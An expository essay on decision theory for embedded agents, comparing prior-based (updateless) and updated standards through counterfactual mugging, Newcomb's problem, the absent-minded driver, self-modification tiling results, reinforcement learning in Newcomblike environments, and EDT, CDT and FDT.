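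Demski also argues from what makes a collection of decisions the decisions of one agent. An animal's organs and habits serve common purposes and, with some exceptions, do not work against each other. Good advice should not make an agent's decisions work against each other either. In the transparent problem, the updating agent's decisions do conflict. Before Omega predicts, the agent would pay up to $979,010 for a lock that will keep it away from the small box, even though it can foresee that it would pay up to $1,000 for a locksmith once it sees the full box.

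I think this is Demski's best argument, because it explains why choices at different times should be judged by one standard. It still doesn't show that the agent must pay in counterfactual mugging. Demski concedes that an agent might care only about the world it is in, and treat learning how the coin landed as part of learning what it cares about. In that case, the agent asked for money on tails and the agent rewarded on heads have different aims. If avoiding conflict requires only Pareto optimality, refusing is as acceptable as paying. The argument is fully convincing only for an agent that already wants to trade a loss in one possible world for a gain in another at the rate set by its prior.

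### Best for each problem, but not for every problem

Even on Demski's definition, the prior standard has a drawback that the updated standard avoids. Every calibrated problem of the permissive kind has an optimal procedure, provided a best policy exists, but the same procedure may not be optimal for all such problems, because the decision point it is given contains updated beliefs but not the prior they came from.

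A machine draws a red or a blue card. On blue, it asks the agent for $100. On red, it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on blue. The probability of red is 0.5 in problem A and 0.005 in problem B. Nothing in the room records these odds, and the agent has no memory of them. After seeing a blue card, the agent has the same beliefs in both problems, namely that the card is blue and that paying will cost $100.

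| | Paying is worth, by the problem's prior | Best answer on blue |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | $4,950 | Pay |
| Problem B | −$49.50 | Refuse |

A procedure that receives only the decision point must respond the same way in both problems. It loses $49.50 on average in B if it pays, and gives up $4,950 on average in A if it refuses. A lottery between paying and refusing does worse than the best policy in both. An updateless agent also uses its own prior, but it does well only in the problem that the prior fits. With a prior of 0.5 for red it pays in both problems, and with a prior of 0.005 it refuses in both.

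If the agent remembers the odds, the example no longer works, because the memory is part of what it observes and so the two situations differ. One could likewise require every decision point to include the agent's prior alongside its updated beliefs. But the prior is then part of the agent, and we have to say which prior a real agent should have. CDT and EDT can give advice without that answer because they have a less demanding aim, which is to find the best action by the agent's current beliefs.

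### Why ain'cha rich?

A more direct argument is based on how much money people end up with. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where the large box is closed, evidential and causal decision theorists agree that people who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000 and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) treats this difference as an initial reason to favour EDT. Critics of CDT press the point by asking "why ain'cha rich?"

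The standard reply is that the predictor rewards irrational people. Lewis argued that those who took both boxes never had a million on offer, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. Meacham grants that this reply is consistent but does not find it very satisfying. The reply explains why a causal decision theorist can keep their view, but it gives an evidential decision theorist little reason to change theirs.

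This argument is about causal and evidential scoring, but it doesn't yet favour choosing by the prior, because an EDT agent that updates on everything it sees also takes only the closed box. To test the prior standard, we need a case in which the agent has already seen the money.

Suppose 1,000 agents who would leave the small box and 1,000 who would take both go through the transparent problem. In the first group, 990 find the large box full and collect $1,000,000 each, while ten find it empty and collect $1,000 each. In the second group, ten find it full and collect $1,001,000 each, while 990 find it empty and collect $1,000 each. The first group collects about 90 times as much on average. But among the agents who found the large box full, those who took both have $1,000 more, and all the agents who found it empty have the same amount.

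Schwarz makes the same point about FDT and CDT. CDT agents do better if we compare agents facing the same choice, but FDT agents may do better if we also count the better choices they tend to face. Everyone agrees that being rich is good, but whether wealth favours FDT or CDT depends on which agents we compare. The prior standard compares everyone who enters the problem, while the updated standard compares only those who have seen the same thing.

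MacAskill found several measures of success in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, including utility over an agent's life, average utility if a dilemma is repeated, and utility in possible worlds other than the agent's own. He adds that the best theory to follow depends on the agent's surroundings. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, any other theory would be better to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" dilemmas, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, but MacAskill objects that they can't define this class. The guarantee avoids this objection because it covers only finite problems where utility depends only on the world and the policy. We would still need to decide which measure of success matters.

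Schwarz points out that an agent with enough pride, who would rather bring the blackmailer down than give in, refuses to pay while following ordinary CDT. If such agents do well, an engineer who wants an agent to prosper could have a reason to change what the agent wants instead of its decision theory.

### Keeping to a plan

Perhaps having adopted the policy gives the agent a reason to follow it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, the view that an agent that has settled on a good plan can rationally carry it out, even at a step it would not choose if it were starting afresh. Brian Hedden defends the opposite view, time-slice rationality, which holds that what you should do now depends only on your present state of mind. On his view, your past self has no more authority over you than another person does. An old plan may be evidence about what is wise, or breaking it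 may have bad consequences, but having made it gives you no further reason to follow it.

Time-slice rationality permits some unattractive results. Meacham discusses Satan's apple, a case from a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 unit to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. She believes that accepting one piece has no bearing on whether she will accept the others.

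One more piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so accepting each piece is better whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts every piece and ends at −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. She knew in advance that this would happen, and she learned nothing along the way that changed her mind.

The guarantee doesn't fit this case neatly because Eve, like the owner of the certificate, has no best policy. She could always do slightly better by stopping one piece later. But any plan to stop after a definite number of pieces is better than what she does, and a resolute Eve would choose such a plan and keep to it.

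Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's trouble on her inability to bind herself, not on ordinary decision theory. Meacham generalizes this into a Binding Principle: if a theory gives a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. The principle concerns binding that adds options to the problem, so that at each step Eve could take an action that leads straight to the outcome of some plan. Meacham distinguishes this from binding that adds willpower, so that she always does what she planned. Willpower alone would not help an Eve who follows ordinary decision theory, because a plan to stop would require her to refuse a piece that she should accept under that theory.

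If the Binding Principle is correct, it also protects updating from the objection that updating agents predictably lose money. An updating agent would bind itself to pay if it could do so before Omega's coin toss, so it misses an average gain of $4,950 because it cannot bind itself. Meacham rejects the principle, arguing that it is problematic for reasons similar to those that undermine an earlier defence of decision theory, which relied on mixed acts (acts chosen by a lottery). Without the principle, the predictable losses of updating agents are some evidence against updating.

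They still don't establish that a person should pay Omega. Resolute choice concerns plans that agents actually made, and in Nesov's story you made no plan, because you hadn't heard of the arrangement before the coin landed. To conclude that you should pay, one must also claim that an agent should keep to the plan it would have made. A person who refuses on tails can reply that she never committed to paying.

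### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Another proposed premise is that a good decision theory should not give its followers reason to replace it. Before Omega's toss, an updating agent has reason to replace its theory, for the same reason that it would want to bind itself, while an agent that scores policies by the prior has no such reason.

Demski and colleagues try to turn that impression into theorems. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it over time. In their model, some actions modify the agent by forcing particular responses to particular observations. Each of these actions has a twin that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent, like a robot pretending to use a soldering iron on its own circuits. If we replace each modification with its twin and put the forced responses directly into the policy, we get the policy's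 effective behaviour.

Their first theorem covers UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes policy fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. A policy that includes self-modification is then worth as much as one that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might be indifferent. The proof is about as short as that of the original guarantee, and the authors find the result unsatisfying for a related reason. One calculation settles everything in advance, so no part of the agent has to trust another part whose choice it can't foresee.

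They therefore turn to the original UDT, which scores by the prior but chooses one response at a time. Their second theorem also assumes policy coordination, meaning that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's individual responses must also look at least as good. Under this assumption, the agent again has no strict preference for modifying itself. The authors call the assumption bold and unjustifiable because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

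In the third theorem, the agent must reason about its later choice without knowing what that choice will be. The proof uses five assumptions, one at a time.

1. **Limited self-modification.** Each modification forces one response to one other observation, and cannot force further modifications.
2. **Fine-grained fairness.** Modifying yourself has the same expected utility as pretending to do so and then giving the forced response anyway. A modification is therefore worth no more than the best available pair of an ordinary action now and a response later.
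3. **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects to do at least as well as that best pair if it acts well now and knows only that its later response will be the one belonging to the pair.
4. **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the later response belonging to the best pair is also the one that looks best by itself.
5. **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose the response that looks best by itself, so being told this adds nothing to its calculation.

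It follows that no modification is worth more than the best ordinary action. An appendix derives the same result from slightly different assumptions. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and name two weaknesses. The agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities, which are hard to define without contradiction. The third assumption also comes close to requiring the agent to know how good its next chess move will be before it knows the move.

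Fine-grained fairness has its own problem, because a later decision may be correlated with things that an earlier act of self-modification is not. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in separate rooms, and each will decide whether to give up $1 so that the other receives $10. Because they reason alike, each thinks the other will give with probability 0.9 if it gives its own dollar, and 0.1 if it keeps it. Scored evidentially, giving is worth 0.9 × $10 − $1 = $8 and keeping is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1, so both expect to give.

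Suppose only one copy can rewire itself beforehand to keep its dollar. The other copy has no such chance and will never learn of it, so the rewiring is no evidence about what the other will do. The first copy still expects the other to give with probability 0.9, so rewiring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 8 for staying as it is. Scoring actions by the prior is therefore not enough to make an agent stable. Fine-grained fairness would require rewiring to be worth 1, the same as deciding later to keep the dollar. Rewiring would be worth 1 if both copies could do it and their choices were correlated in the same way, and then neither would want to.

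Where the assumptions do hold, stability counts in favour of the prior standard, because an updating agent can fail by its own standard and an updateless one doesn't. But stability is a weak test, since an agent whose prior is certain that every coin lands heads is just as stable. The result also depends on when the agent can change. Before the toss, an updating agent wants to become one that pays. If it first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, its updated beliefs give it no reason to change, and it would pay only if it had earlier adopted a general rule for cases it had not yet imagined.

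## Can an agent that decides step by step, or learns, reach the best policy?

An agent that accepts the prior standard still has to find the best policy. The guarantee suggests only comparing every policy, which soon becomes too much work. When V splits by observation, the agent can instead find the best policy by choosing each action separately. Otherwise, choosing separately sometimes leads to the best policy and sometimes leaves the agent with a worse one.

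### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

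He therefore makes the same observation at both exits, and his policy has to treat them alike. It consists of a single number p, the probability of continuing, with a fresh random draw at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, and he reaches the motel if he continues twice, so

V = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always leaving is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25. V peaks at 4/3, when the probability of continuing at each exit is p = 2/3.

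Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the driver will want to abandon his plan on the road. Suppose first that he can't randomize, so his best plan is to continue. When he sees an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving then seems worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He always knew he would see an exit, and his preferences haven't changed, yet he now wants to leave. But if he is a driver who leaves whenever he sees an exit, this must be the first one, and he should continue.

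On their calculation, randomizing doesn't help. A driver with p = 2/3 reaches the second exit on two-thirds of his trips, so on seeing an exit he gives probability 0.6 to its being the first and 0.4 to its being the second. If he could now choose a new p for the rest of the trip, his expected payoff would be

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, not 2/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, but that there is no inconsistency. The calculation that led to 1/3 uses beliefs based on the old policy, but lets the driver's present choice also fix what he does at a later exit. Suppose instead that he controls only what he does now, and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on an average of 2/3 of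 trips, so he weights the exits 1 to 2/3.

| Action now | Payoff if this is the first exit (weight 1) | Payoff if this is the second exit (weight 2/3) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 | 1 | 8/3 |
| Leave | 0 | 4 | 8/3 |

The two actions tie, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Dividing each total by the sum of the weights, 5/3, gives an expected payoff of 1.6 for either action. This is more than the 4/3 he expected in the bar because trips that reach both exits count twice. The division doesn't change the choice because it scales both totals equally.

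### Why the best policy passes the test

The same thing happens in every memoryless environment, where the agent acts on its current observation alone and may make the same observation several times. The test combines CDT with the self-indication assumption (SIA), a rule for beliefs under which the agent weights each situation it might be in by the expected number of times it would be in that situation. For example, in the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between wakings. When she wakes, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3, because a third of wakings, on average, follow heads.

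A policy passes the test if, at every observation it can lead to, each action it might take has the highest expected utility by these beliefs, assuming the agent follows the policy on all other occasions. Every prior-optimal policy passes, provided the agent expects to act only finitely many times. To see why, suppose a policy sometimes takes action b on observation o, although action a has higher expected utility. If a small probability δ is shifted from b to a, each visit to a situation where the agent observes o adds δ times the advantage of a over b in that situation. Changing the action on two visits at once has an effect proportional to δ², which is negligible for small enough δ. The total change in V is therefore positive, so the original policy was not prior-optimal.

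In the driver's case, the weighted total is (4 − 3p) + p for continuing and 4p for leaving. The difference, 4 − 6p, is the slope of V, so the driver can tell from his local comparison which way to adjust p. The two totals are equal only at p = 2/3.

Tewolde and colleagues state the result for finite games with one player and credit it to 2022 work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that an optimal plan is consistent if one treats the driver at each exit as a separate self. The theorem also applies to situations other than forgetfulness. Tewolde and colleagues note that the same kind of game arises when many copies of one program act without sharing information, or when someone simulates an agent before dealing with it.

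Counterfactual mugging is an example if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent. On tails the real agent is asked for $100, and on heads only the copy is, so an agent that is asked gives equal weight to being real and being the copy. If it cares about the money outside the simulation, an ordinary causal calculation gives paying and refusing each the value it had under the prior, so the agent pays. This depends on the agent thinking that it might be the copy, and it has no reason to think so if Omega predicts in some other way.

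A prior-optimal policy also passes EDT's test, but the agent needs different beliefs. An EDT agent treats its present choice as showing what it does every time it makes the same observation, so its beliefs must count each complete course of events once, however often the observation occurs in it. This rule is known as double halving. The agent's response to an observation o can't affect whether it ever sees o, so changing that response affects only the courses of events that include o. Among those, EDT ranks responses as V does. Every trip includes at least one exit, so EDT's score at an exit is exactly 4p − 3p².

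Combining the beliefs from one test with the choices from the other gives a different answer. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, describe the driver's uncertainty by six possibilities, one for each destination at each of two times. Seeing an exit rules out only the possibility that he has already left at the first one. If the two times start out equally likely, his expected payoff after updating is

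2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p)

This is highest when p is about 0.53. A trip past both exits counts twice, as with SIA, and the choice of p applies at both exits, as with EDT.

Milano and Perea argue that only this answer protects the driver from a series of bets that guarantees him a loss. They also object that the calculation made in the bar leaves out his uncertainty about the time. But a driver who uses 0.53 averages about 1.28 per trip, compared with 1.33 for one who uses 2/3, so their answer is an alternative to the prior standard rather than a way of carrying it out.

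### Policies that pass without being best

Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is best. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in identical rooms, each with two buttons. If both press button 1, they win $100. If both press button 2, they win $200. Otherwise they win nothing. Let q be the probability with which each copy presses button 2, so that

V = 100(1 − q)² + 200q²

The best policy is q = 1, worth $200. But if both copies press button 1, neither can gain by changing its own choice, because pressing button 2 alone wins nothing. This policy passes the causal test, though it is worth half as much as the best one. The worst policy, q = 1/3, also passes, because each button wins $66.67 on average given what the other copy does. The slope of V is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum, and the causal test doesn't distinguish between them when both actions tie.

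EDT does better here. The copies make the same observation, so an EDT agent expects the other copy to press the same button it does, and chooses button 2. But in the form of EDT that Tewolde and colleagues study, the agent still assumes its responses to other observations stay fixed. If the rooms had different colours, each copy would take the other's response as given, and both pressing button 1 would satisfy EDT too.

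Every prior-optimal policy therefore passes the EDT test, and every policy that passes the EDT test passes the CDT test, but neither statement holds in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues show both failures in their game with actions L, C, R and X, Y, where V = 5·l·r·x + r·(1 − x) and the best value is 1.25. Always choosing C, with X planned for the other situation, is worth 0. It passes the CDT test because the payoff of 5 requires L on one occasion and R on another, which a single departure from C can't achieve. It fails the EDT test, which allows a switch to mixing L and R on both occasions. Choosing R and Y is worth 1 and passes both tests, because reaching 1.25 requires changing the responses to two different observations at once.

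### Choosing one output at a time

The original version of updateless decision theory, UDT1, had a similar difficulty. Given an input X, an agent using it considered the consequences of its algorithm returning each possible output on X, and chose the output with the best consequences. Dai expected this to produce good joint policies because the agent would take account of how its copies reason, but he then found an example in which it might not.

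Suppose Omega has copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Without talking, each must choose A or B. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose you are copy 1. If you think copy 2 would choose A if you did, by symmetry you should think it would also match a choice of B, so both options seem worthless. If you think copy 2 would do the opposite of what you do, both options seem to be worth $10. Either way, you might as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason in the same way and also choose A, and then you both get nothing.

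Before looking at its own number, UDT1.1 compares rules that give a choice for each number. Two of the four rules win: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". The copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If both select the first rule, each copy then looks up its number, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B.

UDT1 can succeed with a suitable M, the "mathematical intuition" that supplies its probabilities. If M makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever happens, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both turn out to be right. But whoever wrote M this way had already picked the joint policy, which was supposed to be the agent's task.

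UDT1 and UDT1.1 can differ even when there is no tie to break. Suppose an experimenter privately tells each of two copies of an agent which of two buttons to press. Each copy wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does, so obeying is better whatever the other copy does. Suppose also that the agent acts only on what it can prove about its winnings. A UDT1 agent told to press button 1 looks for a proof that pressing it on this input leads to a particular amount. But if the other copy received a different instruction, the amount also depends on how the agent responds to that instruction, which UDT1 leaves unspecified. A UDT1.1 agent can consider the rule "always obey" and prove that following it wins $500.

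Comparing whole policies secures this coordination, but the agent then loses the savings that came from choosing one response at a time.

### Learning from rewards

An agent might avoid the comparison by learning from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that learn by trial and error when the rewards and the next state may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. One of their examples is a cautious self-driving car. Caution prevents accidents on any given day, but once other drivers know that such cars are cautious, they cut the cars off more often.

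The agents in the study are value-based. For each action in each state, an agent estimates the reward to expect after taking it, and over time it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. The button game has three ratifiable policies, q = 0, q = 1/3 and q = 1, which are the same three that pass the causal test.

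Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based agent's policy converges, the limit must be ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the probability of taking an action that is clearly worse by the agent's own estimates shrinks to zero, and that if the policy converges, the estimates approach the true expected rewards under it. Standard learning rules meet the second condition if the environment responds continuously to the policy, the agent keeps trying every action, and the learning rates are suitable. The theorem holds because if the agent settled on a policy that took an inferior action, the agent would eventually estimate that another action was better and move away from that policy.

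This can prevent the agent from learning the best policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability of taking only the closed box, which contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty. The open box contains 5. Taking only the closed box earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The value of the policy is

V = p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is p = 1, always taking one box, which is worth 10. But at every p, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is p = 0, which is worth 5. A value-based agent that meets the theorem's conditions therefore can't converge to taking one box.

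This is consistent with the theorem that every prior-optimal policy passes the causal test, because the two theorems treat the prediction differently. If the predictor ran a copy of the agent, the agent would have to consider both a real and a simulated situation. Taking one box would lose 5 in the real situation and gain 10 in the simulated one, by filling the closed box. The net gain of 5 is the slope of V. In Bell and colleagues' setting, the policy affects the contents of the box directly. The learner never acts inside the prediction, so it never sees the gain of 10, and its estimates reflect only the loss of 5.

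The gap can be much larger. In another of their examples, two actions earn a₁ = 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² and a₂ = −100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of taking the first action. The best policy is p = 0.505, worth about 0.5. But the first action always earns 1 more than the second, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which is worth −24.

The strict theorem may not apply to an agent that soon stops exploring. Such an agent could settle on taking one box because it never learned what taking both would earn, but it could just as easily get stuck with a bad action. Under a weaker theorem, all the actions the agent keeps taking with positive probability must still earn the same, which rules out p = 0.505 in the last example.

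A ratifiable policy always exists when the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy, but the agent may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts your policy and goes to the city where he expects you. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose Damascus or Aleppo with equal probability. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest current value estimate never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. Agents that randomize more smoothly did converge in simulations of a variant whose best policy chooses Aleppo with probability 2/3, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even these agents almost surely never converge, because learning pushes them away from the one ratifiable policy when they get near it.

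These results concern agents that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies and usually converge to the best policy among those they consider. Such a learner could discover that taking one box pays more by comparing the average reward from p = 1 with the average from p = 0. It would have to try each policy often enough to measure its value, and the predictor would have to respond to the policy being tried. The averages would match V only if the worlds came up as often as the prior implies. In Nesov's story, you face Omega once and have no earlier trials to learn from.

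### How hard is the search?

If the agent already has a full description of the problem, it can calculate instead of learning. Tewolde and colleagues report that a player who forgets nothing can find a best policy in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. For a player with imperfect recall, finding a best policy is NP-hard.

Policies that pass the causal test are easier to find. They are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum of V, so an agent can search for one by repeatedly adjusting its policy in the direction that raises V fastest. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an approximate one belongs to the complexity class CLS (continuous local search), at least in games where any observation that can occur has a known minimum frequency. The problem is among the hardest in that class, so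 a fast method that works for every such game is unlikely. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the comparison to several players and finds that, under standard assumptions about complexity, policies stable by CDT are in general strictly easier to find than policies stable by EDT. The two kinds of policy coincide when no player can face the same situation twice in one play.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by switching alone. Games with several forgetful players may not have one. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended Piccione and Rubinstein's idea of separate selves to such games and proved that every finite game has an equilibrium between these selves, even if it has no Nash equilibrium.

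An agent that finds a stable policy still doesn't know how good that policy is compared with others. Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy that passes the causal test reaches a given value, and that the same is true for the EDT test. In the button game, an agent that starts with q below 1/3 and increases V in small steps ends with both copies pressing button 1. To find the policy worth $200, it has to start with q above 1/3 or compare policies with very different values of q.

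## How can an agent score its policies when its prior also describes the agent?

An agent searching for the best q in the button game is given a formula for V. Whoever wrote the formula decided that both copies change their behaviour together. Textbook problems always supply either V or the outcome probabilities for every policy. An embedded agent is part of the world its prior describes, and it has to derive those probabilities itself, from beliefs that also cover what it will do.

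Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, contrast two ways of modelling an agent. In a dualistic model, which suits a program that plays chess, the agent affects its environment only through its actions, and the environment has no other information about it. In a physicalistic model, the environment has a hidden state, s, which contains facts about the agent that the agent can't see. For a single action a followed by a percept e, the agent's beliefs have the form

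P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

The middle factor is the agent's belief about its own action. To calculate an expected utility, the agent needs a probability for each percept, supposing that it takes a given action. The formula doesn't specify which kind of supposition to use, and different kinds can give different values.

### Conditioning on the agent's own choice

EDT conditions on the action, which means dividing by the action's probability, so the result is undefined if that probability is zero. An agent that knows its own program and has worked out that it will turn left gives turning right a probability of zero. Its probabilities conditional on turning right are then undefined, so it can't compare the two actions.

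Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, whatever the hidden state. They admit that the model is then inaccurate, because the agent's actual policy is deterministic. Even with this requirement, a whole policy can have probability zero if the agent's lifetime is unlimited. For example, if the agent thinks each of two actions equally likely at every step, the probability that it follows a given policy for 20 steps is less than one in a million, and that probability halves with each further step. Everitt and colleagues therefore give the agent a fixed, finite lifetime.

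A positive probability makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still be a poor guide. Suppose option A is worth 5 and option B is worth 10 to an agent in working order. There is a 1% chance that the agent has a fault, in which case it picks an option at random and gets 0 from either. The agent also believes that it would pick B with probability x if it were in working order. Conditioning on B gives

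V(B) = 10 × 0.99x / (0.99x + 0.005)

If x is 0.001, B is worth about 1.65 and A about 4.97, because the agent has a fault in nearly all the cases where it picks B. The agent therefore picks A, which fits its belief that it rarely picks B. If x is 0.999, B is worth about 9.95 and A about 0.83, so the agent picks B, which fits its belief that it almost always does.

Experience can correct an agent's mistaken belief about an option only if the agent tries it. Suppose a safe option earns 5 a day, and another option would in fact earn 10 a day. The agent's prior gives an 80% chance that the other option earns 10 a day and a 20% chance that trying it leads to a permanent loss of 100 a day. Over a life of n days, trying it is worth 0.8 × 10n − 0.2 × 100n = −12n, while the safe option is worth 5n. However long the agent lives, it never tries the better option and so never learns that the danger was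 imaginary. If the feared loss lasted only one day and the agent could then return to the safe option, trying the other option would be worth 9n − 21, which is more than 5n for any life of at least six days.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes this effect in environments where one wrong action can cause a permanent loss. An agent that acts optimally under its beliefs avoids actions it thinks are dangerous, so it may never explore enough to overcome the bias in its prior. It still satisfies the guarantee, because no policy is better according to its prior.

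### Conditioning on a whole policy

EDT has two natural extensions to a series of choices. An action-evidential agent conditions only on its next action, while a policy-evidential agent also conditions on how it would act later. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to remove any parasite, and it may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent would get that evidence only on meeting a kitten, so it prefers to see the doctor.

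In this framework, conditioning on a policy means conditioning on the event that the agent's actions agree with the policy in every situation that arises. An agent that scores policies this way from the prior can prefer a worse policy. Suppose rain and a dry day are equally likely, a dry day is worth 10, and rain is worth 0. If it rains, the agent will either hum, which it thinks is 99% likely, or whistle, which lowers the value by 1. The policy of whistling in rain scores about 9.9 and the policy of humming scores about 5, because conditioning on the unlikely action makes rain itself unlikely.

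| Policy | Probability of agreeing with the policy | Probability of rain, given agreement | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hum if it rains | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995 | 0.497 | 5.03 |
| Whistle if it rains | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 | 0.010 | 9.89 |

Both policies are consistent with every dry day, but the whistling policy is consistent with very few rainy days. Conditioning on the whistling policy therefore makes rain seem unlikely, so adopting this unpleasant habit appears to improve the weather.

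Everitt and colleagues foresaw this and ruled it out by requiring the agent to choose the action with the highest value at each point, given what has happened so far. Once it is raining, whistling only lowers the value by 1, so the agent would not whistle, and it can't assume in advance that it will. But an agent committed to the prior standard can't use this fix, because it doesn't rescore its actions after seeing the rain.

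The agent could instead condition on having the policy. The event "I am an agent that would whistle in the rain" can be true on a dry day, and if the event is independent of the weather, conditioning on it leaves the chance of rain at 0.5. Every world in the prior must then specify what the agent would do in situations that never arise in that world. An agent that can work out its own policy also gives every other policy probability zero, so it again cannot condition on the others.

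### Intervening on the choice

CDT replaces conditioning with an intervention, written do(a). The agent keeps its beliefs about the hidden state as they were and sets the action to a:

P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(s) × P(e | s, a)

This doesn't divide by the probability of a, so the agent can evaluate an action it is certain not to take, provided its model specifies what would happen if it did. In the example with the fault, A is now worth 4.95 and B is worth 9.9, whatever the agent believes about its own habits.

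To use an intervention, the designer has to supply a causal graph as well as a probability distribution. Intervening also removes the connection between the agent's choice and anything that predicted it. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the agent's later actions gives the same prediction of the next percept as intervening on the next action alone. Intervening on a whole policy therefore doesn't restore the connection.

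In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the prediction hasn't been made yet, because the contract will make it take one box and so cause a favourable prediction. An evidential agent takes one box without a contract, so it doesn't pay the $300,000.

A different graph could include the agent's policy, with arrows from it to both the action and the prediction. Intervening on the policy would then give the textbook values. But someone would have to decide which parts of the world depend on the policy, as AlephNeil did by drawing a tree.

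### Supposing that a mathematical fact is otherwise

Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to score policies without specifying by hand what depends on the agent's decision. An agent using FDT treats its decision algorithm as a mathematical function. When it supposes that the function has a different output, it also supposes changes in everything that depends on the function, including an accurate predictor's forecast.

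The actual output is a mathematical fact, so this supposition is impossible in the same way as 7 being even. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to assign probabilities under an impossible supposition, and that there are no good models for doing so. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, but they accept whatever follows until they reach a contradiction. If FDT worked like this, supposing that it recommends taking both boxes would imply both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

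Schwarz also argues that the altered beliefs would break the laws of probability. The agent must stay certain of basic arithmetic to calculate anything, but some basic arithmetic facts imply the function's actual output. The agent would then be certain of those facts while denying what follows from them.

It is also unclear what else should change when we suppose that the function has a different output. Say the function outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. If supposing that it outputs A in the first can change its output in the second, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere. In Schwarz's example, someone would be miserable as a parent, but values existing and thinks their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, this person might never have been born, so FDT advises them to have a child.

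Schwarz asks why an agent shouldn't suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A, which is an ordinary possibility. That seems reasonable for a person who is unsure of their own character. It doesn't help a program that knows its source code, because a mathematical fact would again have to be different for it to be the other kind of agent. A program that hasn't worked out its output could treat the output as uncertain, but it would then need probabilities for unproved mathematical statements.

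One of Schwarz's complaints about FDT does not apply to policies. He objects that FDT favours refusing blackmail because refusing makes the threat less likely, and so evaluates the act of refusing by cases in which nobody refuses anything. An agent with a policy of refusing has that policy even when no threat arrives.

### The five-and-ten problem

A program could act on what it can prove about its own choices instead of using probabilities. Such a program can make a simple mistake because, in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.

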